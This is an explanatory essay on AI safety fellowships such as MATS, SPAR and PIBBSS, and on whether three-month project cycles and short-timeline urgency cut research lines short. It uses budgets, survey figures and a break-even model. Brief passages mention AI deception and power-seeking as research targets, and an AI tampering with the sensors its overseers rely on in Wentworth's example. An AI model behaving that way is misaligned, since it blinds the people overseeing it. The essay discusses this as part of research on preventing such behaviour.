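# Short project cycles in alignment fellowships and the depth of research lines

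## What are alignment fellowships, and what is the worry about short projects?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers the security of AI systems, the policies that govern them and their potential misuse. Many researchers enter this field through a fellowship, a funded, fixed-term programme in which a participant does a research project under a mentor. In most of these programmes, the participant spends the whole term, about three months, on one project.

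Alignment fellowships developed in response to a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS, a non-profit that runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations have too few senior researchers who can mentor junior ones. A researcher who takes on a newcomer without a fellowship programme also has to find money, a desk and time for project management. MATS handles these, and the mentor gets research assistance and some practice in supervising. Newcomers can use a fellowship to enter the field without earlier work on AI safety. The AI company Anthropic announced its own fellowship, with a first cohort due in March 2025, for engineers and researchers who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it.

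### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) began in late 2021. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have since taken part and produced more than 220 papers. In January 2026, MATS gave the totals as over 500 researchers and 160 papers.

Applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy, and then apply to streams within them. A stream is the group of fellows who work under one mentor or team on a shared agenda, and streams differ widely in how fellows get their projects. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised an Anthropic stream in which mentors pitch ideas at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, and project work begins in the second week. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and let the fellow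 decide how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor instead invited project ideas that the mentor had not yet thought of. Fellows usually have a single project, but most of those at the Alignment Research Center, a small group that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work on several.

The main phase of a MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for 10 weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. It was the programme's first autumn cohort, and with it MATS moved to three fellowships a year. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive a stipend of $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and office space.

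Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them scope the project and get it moving again when it stalls. Research managers also give career advice and help with conference submissions, among other things. Fellows traditionally submit a written research plan midway through the programme, when a twelve-week project has about six weeks left, and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme.

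### The other programmes

Several organisations run similar programmes. Kairos runs SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs mentees with mentors remotely. AI Safety Camp is also online and puts participants into teams. Pivotal brings about 25 fellows at a time to London. PIBBSS takes about 20 researchers per cohort, mostly at doctoral or postdoctoral level, from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. (The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.) GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, sets out the current terms of its fellowship in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Anthropic's programme gives outside researchers funding and mentors from the company.

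| Programme | Length | Hours and place | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | Usually 40 hours a week; Berkeley or London | Train researchers and founders for AI safety |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 hours a week; remote | Let newcomers try research and mentors practise managing it |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | 10 hours a week; online | Let newcomers test their fit for the field |
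| Pivotal | 9 weeks | In person; London | Enlarge the group of people working on AI safety |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | Full-time; London or Cape Town | Bring expertise from other disciplines into AI safety |
| GovAI | 3 months | Full-time; London | Launch or speed up careers in AI governance |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Full-time | Investigate Anthropic's priority safety questions and publish the results |

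Other fellowships are similar. ERA, in Cambridge, lasts 10 weeks. LASR Labs lasts 13, and its organisers arrange the whole programme around a team of three or four people writing and submitting one paper. The usual project cycle, from choosing a project to the final write-up or talk, is therefore 9 to 13 weeks. Anthropic's fellowship is longer, but it has been shortened. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and by the time more than 200 people had taken part, the term was four months.

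Calendar length is a poor guide to how much work goes into a project. Twelve weeks at MATS come to 480 hours. An AI Safety Camp team member who works the expected ten hours a week puts in about 130, and a SPAR mentee puts in 65 to 260. At 65 hours, a "three-month project" is less than two weeks of full-time work. Complaints about the three-month format therefore do not apply equally to all of these programs, and a part-time project that goes no further may simply have been a way for someone to find out whether research suits them without committing many hours.

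The organisers' aims also matter. Most of the purposes in the table concern people's careers and skills, and whether they join the field at all. Anthropic and LASR Labs put more weight on a published result. None of the programmes makes it a main aim that someone should still be working on a fellow's question two years later, which is what critics say is missing.

### The worry

A research line is a series of studies on one question or method, each building on the last, by the same people or their successors. It is narrower than a topic. Someone who spends two summers on unrelated questions about the inner workings of language models has worked on one topic, interpretability, but has not continued a research line.

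The worry is that short project cycles, combined with urgency framing, lead people to start many research lines but sustain few. Urgency framing means presenting research or career choices as governed by short timelines, the belief that transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive within a few years. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is a strong example. Its writer, who had spent about seven months applying for jobs and fellowships, advises readers with short timelines, savings and the ability to motivate themselves to stop waiting for acceptance and start on whatever needs doing. Programmes tend to use milder language. MATS calls the reduction of risks from powerful AI one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges", which conveys pressure but gives no date. Determining how much such wording changes what fellows choose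 to work on would require evidence beyond a recruitment notice.

Some of the concern about length comes from inside the programmes. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a writer speaking for MATS discusses "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes found a new way of doing research. The writer says that Connectors often take years to develop and that the ideal programme for them would run 12 to 24 months. MATS offered ten weeks and an optional four-month extension at the time, which the writer considered far from suitable for training them. This argument covers only one rare type of researcher and doesn't show that ten weeks is too short for others. The writer also notes that employers in the field have little demand for Connectors.

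MATS has since conceded more broadly that some important problems need years of work. In August 2026 it launched a residency that funds researchers to pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes the target problems as ones that "take years, not weeks", including how to keep oversight of AI systems whose work humans can no longer review. MATS has a motive to stress how long the work takes, since it is advertising posts of up to two years. Still, it and the critics agree on this premise, and the remaining dispute is whether three-month fellowships hinder such work or supply it with people and ideas.

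The worry about short cycles is about how long researchers stay with a problem. It is easy to confuse with a complaint about which problems they choose, but a field could have either fault without the other. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes the complaint about choice. It starts from the position that "streetlighting", or picking problems because they are tractable, has mostly won in alignment research, and it mostly takes this as given instead of arguing for it.

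The first half of the worry, that fellowships start many projects, is hard to deny. Two part-time programmes offered over 150 projects in half a year. SPAR offered more than 130 in spring 2026, up from 80 the previous autumn, when it had 309 mentees. AI Safety Camp listed another 27 public projects for its January to April 2026 edition.

The second half is less clear, because a short project can belong to a long line of research. A mentor who runs a stream cohort after cohort can hand an unfinished question to the next fellow. In an appeal for donations, AI Safety Camp's organisers mention research agendas that the camp has hosted repeatedly and say that longer-term funding would be especially valuable for them. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some fellows extended work they had already begun, while others moved into entirely new areas. Treating each three-month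 project as a separate line would therefore overstate the problem.

### Finishing, staying and continuing

People who argue about whether fellowships work often mean different things by success. One is project completion, where the project ends in a public result such as a paper, post or codebase. Another is field retention, where an alumnus still works on AI safety, whatever the topic. A third is line continuation, where the project's author or others later continue to work on its question or method.

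Ines, an invented fellow, has a physics degree and a place on a twelve-week programme. She trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect when the model gives a false answer that contradicts information it has. She wants to find out whether the probe still works after the model has been trained further. In week twelve she presents a poster showing that the probe keeps working in two models but fails in a third, and she does not know why. She posts a short paper and the code. A month later a safety organisation hires her to test whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Two years later she is still there and good at the job.

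Ines finished her project and stayed in the field, but nobody has found out why the third model was different. Her mentor has moved on to other things, and the code no longer runs on current models. Any programme would be glad to count her among its alumni, but the critics are concerned with whether the research continues, and by that measure her fellowship left nothing behind. A line of research can also continue after the researcher leaves the field, as it would have if Ines had gone back to physics and a fellow in the next cohort had taken up the third model.

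The figures that programmes publish mostly cover the parts of this story that went well. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 have stayed in the field. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work, which is close to a completion rate. Ines would count as a success in both figures.

To test the worry, someone would have to take every project from a cohort that ended at least two years ago, search for later work by anyone on the same question or method, and report the share that continued. The search would have to include failures, since a list of famous successes cannot show how many projects led nowhere. A low share would not by itself show that short projects are a problem, because research lines end in every setting and some should. If a method plainly fails in week ten, dropping it is good judgement. The share would need to be compared with the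 share for similar newcomers who had a year or two to work on similar questions. Even that comparison would not separate the effect of project length from that of urgency, because a researcher with two years of funding who expects transformative AI in three may switch topics as readily as a fellow with twelve weeks.

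## How does a three-month limit shape what fellows work on?

Ines, the invented fellow from the previous section, never learned why her probe failed in the third model. How often real fellows end up in the same position depends on how they spend their twelve weeks, and they spend a good part of that time on things other than experiments.

### The steps of a project

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes a cohort of 60 people, whom MATS then called scholars. In a survey, about a quarter had "total creative control" over their research direction, about a quarter picked from a list or received a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. For summer 2026, MATS told applicants that most fellows scope a project with their mentor during the early weeks.

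At SPAR, mentors do much of this work before anyone applies. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley proposed one of the 137 projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list. They wanted to map the internal signatures of deception and power-seeking in AI models and use them to build a "neural circuit breaker" that halts harmful behaviour. Anyone who joined knew the method and the intended product on the first day.

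The fellow then learns the tools. The 2023 scholars had a month of remote training before the main phase, with reading lists from their mentors and a general course on alignment. Some still needed help with debugging or with new software such as TransformerLens, a code library for examining the internals of language models. Rocket and colleagues list this as a gap in what MATS offered.

Many fellows have only early results when the midway research plan is due. In 2023 the plan had to name the risk from AI that motivated the work, explain how the research would reduce that risk, and lay out a concrete project. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, giving an average mark of 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most points on the risk and on how their work would reduce it, and did better on the project.

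The plan affects who gets more time. For summer 2026, MATS based extension decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's two milestones, the plan and the final poster. A fellow whose first idea has just failed must therefore write a persuasive plan for an idea she has barely tried. In 2023, however, some mentors told their scholars to put research ahead of the plan.

The 2023 MATS scholars ended the main phase with ten-minute talks, and their peers awarded up to 50 points for what they had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. Most had not yet written a paper. MATS expected scholars to turn their projects into publications, usually their first, during the extension, which for that cohort ran from mid-September to the new year. In the spring 2024 extension, MATS research managers focused on conference papers. Other programmes fit the writing into the main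 phase. According to Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London*, most fellows complete a research paper or report of 10 to 20 pages.

Fellows also have to find their next post, often before they have anything to show. Applications for MATS's summer 2026 programme closed on 18 January for a June start, and tests and interviews ran through March. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that many winter cohorts had closed to applicants by October. A fellow who began at MATS in late September and wanted one of those places had to apply before the project started or within its first few weeks.

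Application forms can be short, and MATS estimates that its own takes one to two hours. The later stages take longer. One mentor in 2023 asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 20, on a small open problem. Many of that year's scholars also applied for grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds independent AI safety research among other things, and reused parts of their research plans in those applications.

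### A budget for 480 hours

The illustrative budget below uses invented figures. It assumes that Ines works twelve 40-hour weeks and writes her paper before the programme ends.

| Activity | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Reading and choosing a question | 60 |
| Learning the tools and reproducing a published probe | 60 |
| Experiments up to a first clear result | 100 |
| Research plan | 20 |
| Meetings with mentor and research manager | 36 |
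| Seminars, workshops and short talks | 24 |
| Poster | 20 |
| Paper and code release | 80 |
| Applications for the next post | 40 |
| Left over | 40 |
| **Total** | **480** |

Meetings and seminars take five hours a week, which leaves 35 for the project. At that rate Ines gets her first clear result near the end of week seven, about a week after her plan is due. If the result is good, she has only 40 hours, or one working week, to follow it up, including any work on the puzzle of the third model.

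If her first idea fails and she switches to a related question that uses the same tools, she needs perhaps 30 hours of reading and another 100 of experiments, but she has only 40 hours. She could make up the missing 90 by working an extra 18 hours a week for the last five weeks. She could also put off the paper until an extension, if she gets one, which would free 80 hours and leave her ten short. About 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension. Starting with a ready-made question from her mentor would have saved her most of the first 60 hours.

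Different assumptions would change these numbers, but a second attempt still wouldn't fit comfortably. An experienced programmer who needs ten hours for the tools instead of 60 would have 90 hours spare, which is too few for another attempt. In a nine-week programme, the same project wouldn't fit even if everything worked, because it would take 425 hours and only 360 are available. Fellows who finish a paper in nine weeks must be saving time somewhere, most likely by starting from a narrower question.

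### Which questions fit

Three months leaves little slack, so it makes sense for fellows to prefer questions they can answer quickly. A fellow can find out in an afternoon whether a probe detects false answers on a test set, and loses only a day if it doesn't. Someone trying to define what it would mean for a model to "believe" something may work for a month without knowing whether the definition is any good.

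Existing code helps for the same reason. A fellow who can load a published model, a standard dataset and a library that someone else maintains will get a first result weeks before one who has to build them. Mentors with an established line of work usually have such code to share, so the time limit also pushes fellows towards questions their mentors are already studying. This helps continue the mentor's research line, but may limit the fellow's independence.

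Fellows also have career reasons to want a publishable result. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than at the start. Three months is enough time to produce a paper on a question with one method, one comparison and one main finding, but not on a question that needs three linked studies, even if the first would be easy.

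The lack of time limits theory most directly. Replication, or repeating someone else's study to see whether the result holds, can be quick, and many fellows probably do some of it while learning their tools. But a successful replication confirms what readers already believed, and it does less for a newcomer's publication record than a new finding. Infrastructure, such as a shared dataset or testing software, becomes valuable when other people use it for years and somebody fixes the bugs, but the fellow who built it has usually moved on by the time the bug reports arrive. These are inferences from fellows' incentives, and they won't hold where a mentor deliberately assigns such work.

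Some of the selection happens at admission. The ten-hour test mentioned above was for a stream in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. The mentor did not expect applicants to solve the problem but did require them to show progress within a few days' work. Another mentor asked applicants whether a particular mathematical idealisation of rational choice captures what a powerful intelligence is. Quite different people may do well on that question.

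In the discussion below the 2023 retrospective, MATS explained that some mentors also play down research outputs and encourage scholars to change direction often, so that they develop better judgement about what to work on. In those streams, a dropped project can be a sign that the training is working, but it still leaves nothing for anyone to continue.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

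John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, thinks this kind of selection has pushed the whole field towards easy problems. Wentworth argues this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) using two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or AI Safety Camp after computer science degrees.

Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers could not catch a false report. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, where AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can reach a better verdict. He gets some small but tangible results and continues, and funders keep paying him.

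Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress but can hardly tell whether it will matter, so they reward visible progress. When this happens with hundreds of newcomers, most of the field ends up working on problems like Bob's, even if nobody is foolish or dishonest.

Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism. Carol, a third newcomer, is also working on latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, which would hide the failures they need to learn from. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she sees no way to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version is useful at the margin, or that future AI systems will handle the rest. A deadline ten weeks away would presumably make the easier problem more tempting.

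Wentworth mainly blames recruitment, though, and does not blame the deadline. University clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, bring in undergraduates who, Wentworth argues, lack the technical background to find a way into the hard problems. They would need to reach roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist, which takes years of study. If Wentworth is right, having two years instead of three months would help Alice only if she spent much of the time studying.

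The argument also complicates the worry that fellowships start research lines and fail to sustain them. On Wentworth's account, fellowships can produce plenty of lasting lines like Bob's on tractable questions, while people leave the hard questions after one project. Counting the lines that survive would make such a field look healthy despite this loss.

Later reviewers of the post disagreed about how much of this to accept. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, since tractability is a good reason to pick a problem, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. In the summer 2023 cohort, 23% had a doctorate or were working towards one and 37% had at most a bachelor's degree, so neither clever undergraduates nor trained scientists represent the whole group. Another reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful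 but thought that people can do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity, without directly targeting the central problem. Wentworth allows that the easy problems may be the right ones. The selection model explains why people would drift towards them, but showing that the drift does harm requires a separate argument.

### Did MATS favour clear feedback too much?

A similar argument had taken place in the comments on the summer 2023 retrospective. A third of that cohort's final projects involved evaluations, which test what AI systems do, or demonstrations, which show a danger in a working example. A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. One commenter thought these shares partly confirmed worries about "Goodhart-ing", which means pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal until it stops tracking the goal. The commenter worried that MATS was concentrating on legible projects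 with clear feedback loops at the expense of more speculative and neglected ones.

Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the retrospective, disagreed. Kidd replied that MATS was mainly a programme for prosaic alignment, which is work on AI systems built much like current ones, so most of its projects should be prosaic. Kidd added that projects that frequently "touch reality" often had the highest expected value. MATS also supported speculative agendas, mainly because exploring them might lead to a new way of thinking about the problem. Kidd's examples from that summer included agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave). Kidd also acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors.

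When someone asked what the shares should have been, the answer was perhaps half as large or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. Halving them would bring the two categories from about 53% of projects to about 27%, ignoring projects that fell into both. MATS replied that it had turned away only about two people who had offered to mentor. If so, MATS could not have changed the mix much by choosing differently among those who offered, though it might have recruited more widely.

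Nobody in the exchange blamed the length of the programme, even though the main phase that summer lasted only eight weeks. Kidd's explanation was strategy and money. What researchers choose to work on when they have no fellowship deadline gives this some support. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and towards problems where it could measure progress empirically. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, mentored at MATS in 2023. When mentors believe in quick feedback on principle, their fellows will choose questions with quick feedback however long the programme is.

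*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Garg on 2 December 2026, gives a broader view of what mentors offer. After months of applying for AI safety posts and reading project descriptions, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with research themes. Garg suggests that each project is a bet, and that together they show where the field is placing its bets on the next researchers.

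This method works well for identifying which themes mentors offer. It is less suited to showing what fellows end up doing, because the lists date from before anyone has chosen, changed or abandoned a project. A MATS stream can also contain several projects, while a SPAR entry is a single project, so equal counts may represent different amounts of work. To attribute a theme's popularity to the three-month limit, one would need to apply the same labels to research outside fellowships, by doctoral students or permanent staff, and see whether the theme is just as popular there.

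### Do theory programmes escape?

Dovetail, a small group working on agent foundations, tried the three-month format twice. Its founder first led a project at AI Safety Camp and then ran a paid fellowship for four people. Both times, participants spent most of the three months getting up to speed. The paid fellows wrote four explainers of existing ideas and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The founder thought that an empirical team can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run an experiment and analyse it within three months, but that agent foundations seems to need longer to produce anything worth communicating.

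The founder acknowledged other possible causes, including limited skill at leading research and having fellows spend time on explainers. Part-time hours may also explain some of the apparent slowness of theory. The fellowship paid for about 1,000 hours of work across four people, or about 250 each, roughly half of what a MATS fellow works in twelve weeks. The founder extended the fellowship by four months with the same people, expecting a much better chance of results now that they knew the material.

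Iliad, which runs programmes for mathematically trained researchers, tries to teach the background before research begins. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a 2026 programme with a month-long taught course in subjects such as learning theory and agent foundations, and a separate three-month fellowship for mentored research. Someone could take the course in April and start the fellowship in June. Iliad looks for people who have, or are working on, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, though it does not require the degree. In Ines's budget, this moves a large part of the first 120 hours out of the project.

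The organisers say that three months then gives fellows adequate time for substantial research outputs. They wrote this while recruiting, before the summer cohort began. Dovetail's experience suggests that a month of preparation may be too little for some subjects, though Iliad's fellows arrive with stronger training and work in person. In both programmes, mentors chose theory in advance, so fellows did not have to weigh it against quicker work, but the time limit still affects how large a piece of theory a fellow can take on.

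More time does not solve the problem of feedback either. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for theoretical work on alignment. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output. The project had not generated enough concrete problems and its path to reducing risk was unclear, so the team had "a severe lack of feedback loops". Kwa attributed this to inexperience, the lead researcher's unusual methods and poor communication, but did learn to think more concretely about cognition. A fellow on such a project could easily spend a year without discovering that the question was a bad one, whereas a deadline would at least have made that clear.

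### What AI coding agents change

AI coding agents, which write, run and debug programs with little supervision, could make the limit much less restrictive. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an agent halves the time Ines spends on learning tools and running experiments. Her first attempt then takes 80 fewer hours, which leaves her 120 to spare instead of 40. A second attempt takes 80 hours instead of 130, so she can fit it in with a week left over and no longer has to postpone her paper.

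Theory fellows may also save time on preparation. When an applicant asked Iliad whether a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics courses would be enough, the organisers said yes and added that "Claude can fill in the rest", referring to Anthropic's AI model. The reply was light-hearted, but it fits a programme that has to prepare people from several disciplines for research in a month.

How much the time saved by agents benefits the research depends on how programmes and fellows use it. Mentors may come to expect more from twelve weeks, which would use up the spare time. Fellows may also use it to write a second paper instead of resolving an open question in the first, particularly while they see a thin publication record as the main obstacle to getting a job. Programmes could find out how the time is used by recording when each fellow gets a first clear result and what the fellow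 does next, then comparing cohorts from before and after agents became good at this work.

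## Does belief in short timelines justify shorter projects?

A researcher who expects transformative AI in two years has a reason not to start a three-year project. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

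### How urgency reaches researchers

Newcomers encounter arguments for urgency early, in career advice. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) summarises an interview with Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good. Todd thinks AI could take over AI research within a few years, in which case the chance to influence what happens may soon pass. Todd recommends a guide to moving into the field in three months, but that timeline is for changing jobs, not for research. Todd also describes a scenario in which AI progress stalls for decades, and says that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date.

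*Stop Applying And Get To Work* objects that people who keep getting better at applications learn to look competent instead of becoming competent. It suggests picking a risk and a few promising ways to reduce it, finding out who already works on them, and offering those people specific help. Anyone who follows this advice joins an existing project, which could help sustain a research line. A footnote gives an example from outside research. Bryce Robertson volunteered for the organisation behind AISafety.com, a collection of resources for the field, and ended up running it.

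One commenter replied that the advice was good but had little to do with timelines, since people who start on what needs doing get more done in every field. Another had seen people pressured to leave jobs or degrees, and feel uncommitted if they stayed. Anna Salamon had heard similar things by 2022, and in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* recalls various people explaining that they had put parts of normal life on hold because of AI. These anecdotes suggest that urgency affects how some people live, but none involves a choice between a short project and a long one.

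Programmes plan around forecasts too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme was preparing for a median date of 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028. Kidd advised people to "front load your concern" towards earlier dates, which leave less time for research and policy. But Kidd compared MATS to an index fund, with many bets and a few moonshots, and saw plenty of room for research that would take people decades.

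The clearest reports of urgency changing how researchers work are about publishing. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complains in the same article that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

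Hilton was describing how other people might think, and both were talking about getting results out, not about choosing questions. Skipping the paper can even leave more time for research. In Ines's budget, it would free 80 hours, enough for two more weeks on the puzzle of the third model.

Researchers have other reasons not to publish. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside universities tended to give three: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons is about timelines, although urgency might partly explain why they were busy. One reader of the Transformer article objected that most MATS scholars do publish at main conferences. Another, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed that the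 field puts too much weight on fast "progress" within existing ideas, and linked this to a start-up mindset.

None of these accounts separates the effect of urgency from that of programme length. A programme could separate them better by asking every fellow in a cohort for a timeline forecast before projects begin. All the fellows would have the same twelve weeks, so programme length could not explain why those with the shortest timelines chose quicker questions or dropped them sooner afterwards, if they did. Comparing a short programme with a long one would be less informative, since people who expect AI soon may prefer the short one. According to Kidd, MATS had not surveyed even its mentors about their timelines as of January 2026.

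### A break-even model

A simple model shows how much short timelines should favor shorter projects. Suppose a researcher has two years and can do either one two-year project or eight consecutive three-month projects. Transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in each quarter, provided it has not already arrived. Each short project finished before it arrives is worth 1, the long project is worth V if finished before then, and unfinished projects are worth nothing. How large must V be for the two plans to be equally good?

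Let M be the median arrival time in years. The chance that AI has still not arrived halves every M years, so the chance of getting through any one quarter is

r = 2^(−1/(4M)).

The short projects end after one quarter, two quarters and so on up to eight, so together they are worth r + r² + … + r⁸ on average. The long project ends after eight quarters and is worth V × r⁸. The two plans break even when

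V = (r + r² + … + r⁸) / r⁸ = 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r⁷.

With no deadline, r is 1 and V is 8. With a median of two years, r is about 0.917, so each term is about 9% larger than the one before and the eight terms add up to about 11.

| Median arrival | Chance that the two-year project ends in time | Short projects that end in time, on average | Break-even V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deadline | 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
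| 14 years | 91% | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 7 years | 82% | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| 2 years | 50% | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 1 year | 25% | 4.0 | 15.9 |

Fourteen years is roughly Erdil's median, and seven years was Kidd's in January 2026. At either of these, the deadline barely changes the comparison.

Even a two-year median raises the value the long project needs to match the series by less than 40%, because the short projects face the same risk. The long project loses half its expected value, but the short ones lose almost a third of theirs because they end after 13.5 months on average, only 10.5 months before the long one.

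Timelines therefore change the choice only when V falls within a limited range. A long project worth 20 short ones is the better choice even with a median timeline of one year, while the short projects are better if the long one is worth only six of them, even with no deadline.

Ines's budget gives a rough estimate of V. She spends 120 of her 480 hours choosing a question and learning the tools, which leaves 360. Someone who does eight unrelated projects spends those 120 hours eight times, while one long project of the same total length requires them only once and leaves 3,720 hours, as many as 10.3 short projects provide. If value were proportional to those hours, the long project would win whenever the median was longer than about two and a half years. This estimate of V is too low if later results build on earlier ones, and too high if most ideas fail and trying several is better.

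### Relaxing the assumptions

For a two-year project, the median matters less than the chance that AI arrives in the next two years. Erdil's median of 14 years would imply a 9% chance of arrival within two years if the chance were constant over time, but Erdil gives about 20% before 2029, which raises the break-even value from 8.4 to about 8.8. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Todd cites, puts the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 at 60%. If that counts as the deadline, the break-even value is about 12.4. The two break-even values differ by only about 40%, although the forecasts are far apart and concern different events.

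Long projects also tend to produce some results before they end. Suppose half the value of the two-year project comes in equal instalments at the end of each quarter. With a two-year median, the break-even value then falls from 11 to 9.3. If all the value comes in instalments, the break-even value falls to 8, the same as with no deadline, because the researcher gets results as early as someone doing short projects. Short timelines are therefore a reason to produce usable results often, but not to change the research question each time. Eight linked three-month studies could produce results every quarter and still form a research line.

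Results also need time before anyone uses them. An equal delay for both plans reduces both values by the same proportion, so the break-even value doesn't change. But a three-month study may need a follow-up before an AI company would act on it, while a two-year project can include that follow-up. If results from short studies take a year longer to become useful, the break-even value at a two-year median falls from 11 to 7.8, which removes the advantage that the deadline gave short studies. On the same assumptions, Hobbhahn's three-month wait for a conference reduces a result's expected value by about 8%, and by much less if people read the paper online first.

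AI may also speed up later work. If research goes twice as fast after the first year, both plans finish in 18 months, and the break-even value at a two-year median falls to about 9.7. The long project gains more because more of its value depends on the later months.

### Arguments for going faster, or waiting

Faster tools are also a reason to put off large projects. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* borrows an argument from space travel: a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2040 would probably overtake one launched in 2025, because propulsion will have improved. Similarly, a multi-year training run begun in 2022 would have produced a language model no better than one from a much shorter run begun in 2024. The writer resolves not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now, and thinks this holds whatever one believes about AGI timelines.

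This argument is strong for writing software or running large experiments, which AI can already speed up. It is weaker for work that must happen in sequence or over calendar time. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) lists "serial depth" among the reasons why some work is worth more when it starts early. If each step depends on the one before, adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. A researcher who waits for better tools also gets no practice in choosing questions.

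Another argument for speed is that an early arrival would be more dangerous and fewer people would be prepared for it, so work that is ready in time does more good. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, partly supports this. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early arrival carries a greater risk that a few people seize power.

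For someone trying to prevent a takeover, aiming at 2027 therefore does more good only if they can reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more in that case, such as by more than 1.5 percentage points rather than 1. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once could do this. Few fellows are in that position, since many spend their first weeks learning the tools. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and does not consider how likely each date is, which also affects where someone should aim.

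### Could AI finish the work?

The break-even model treats a project that is unfinished when AI arrives as worthless, but Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that such a project can still be useful. AI systems may soon be able to carry on alignment research, and people will be better able to direct them towards a line of research that someone has already partly worked out. Without such a start, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which may have no practical use for decades if humans do all the work. Kidd similarly suggested in the Cognitive Revolution interview that AI labour might compress decades of technical work into a short period.

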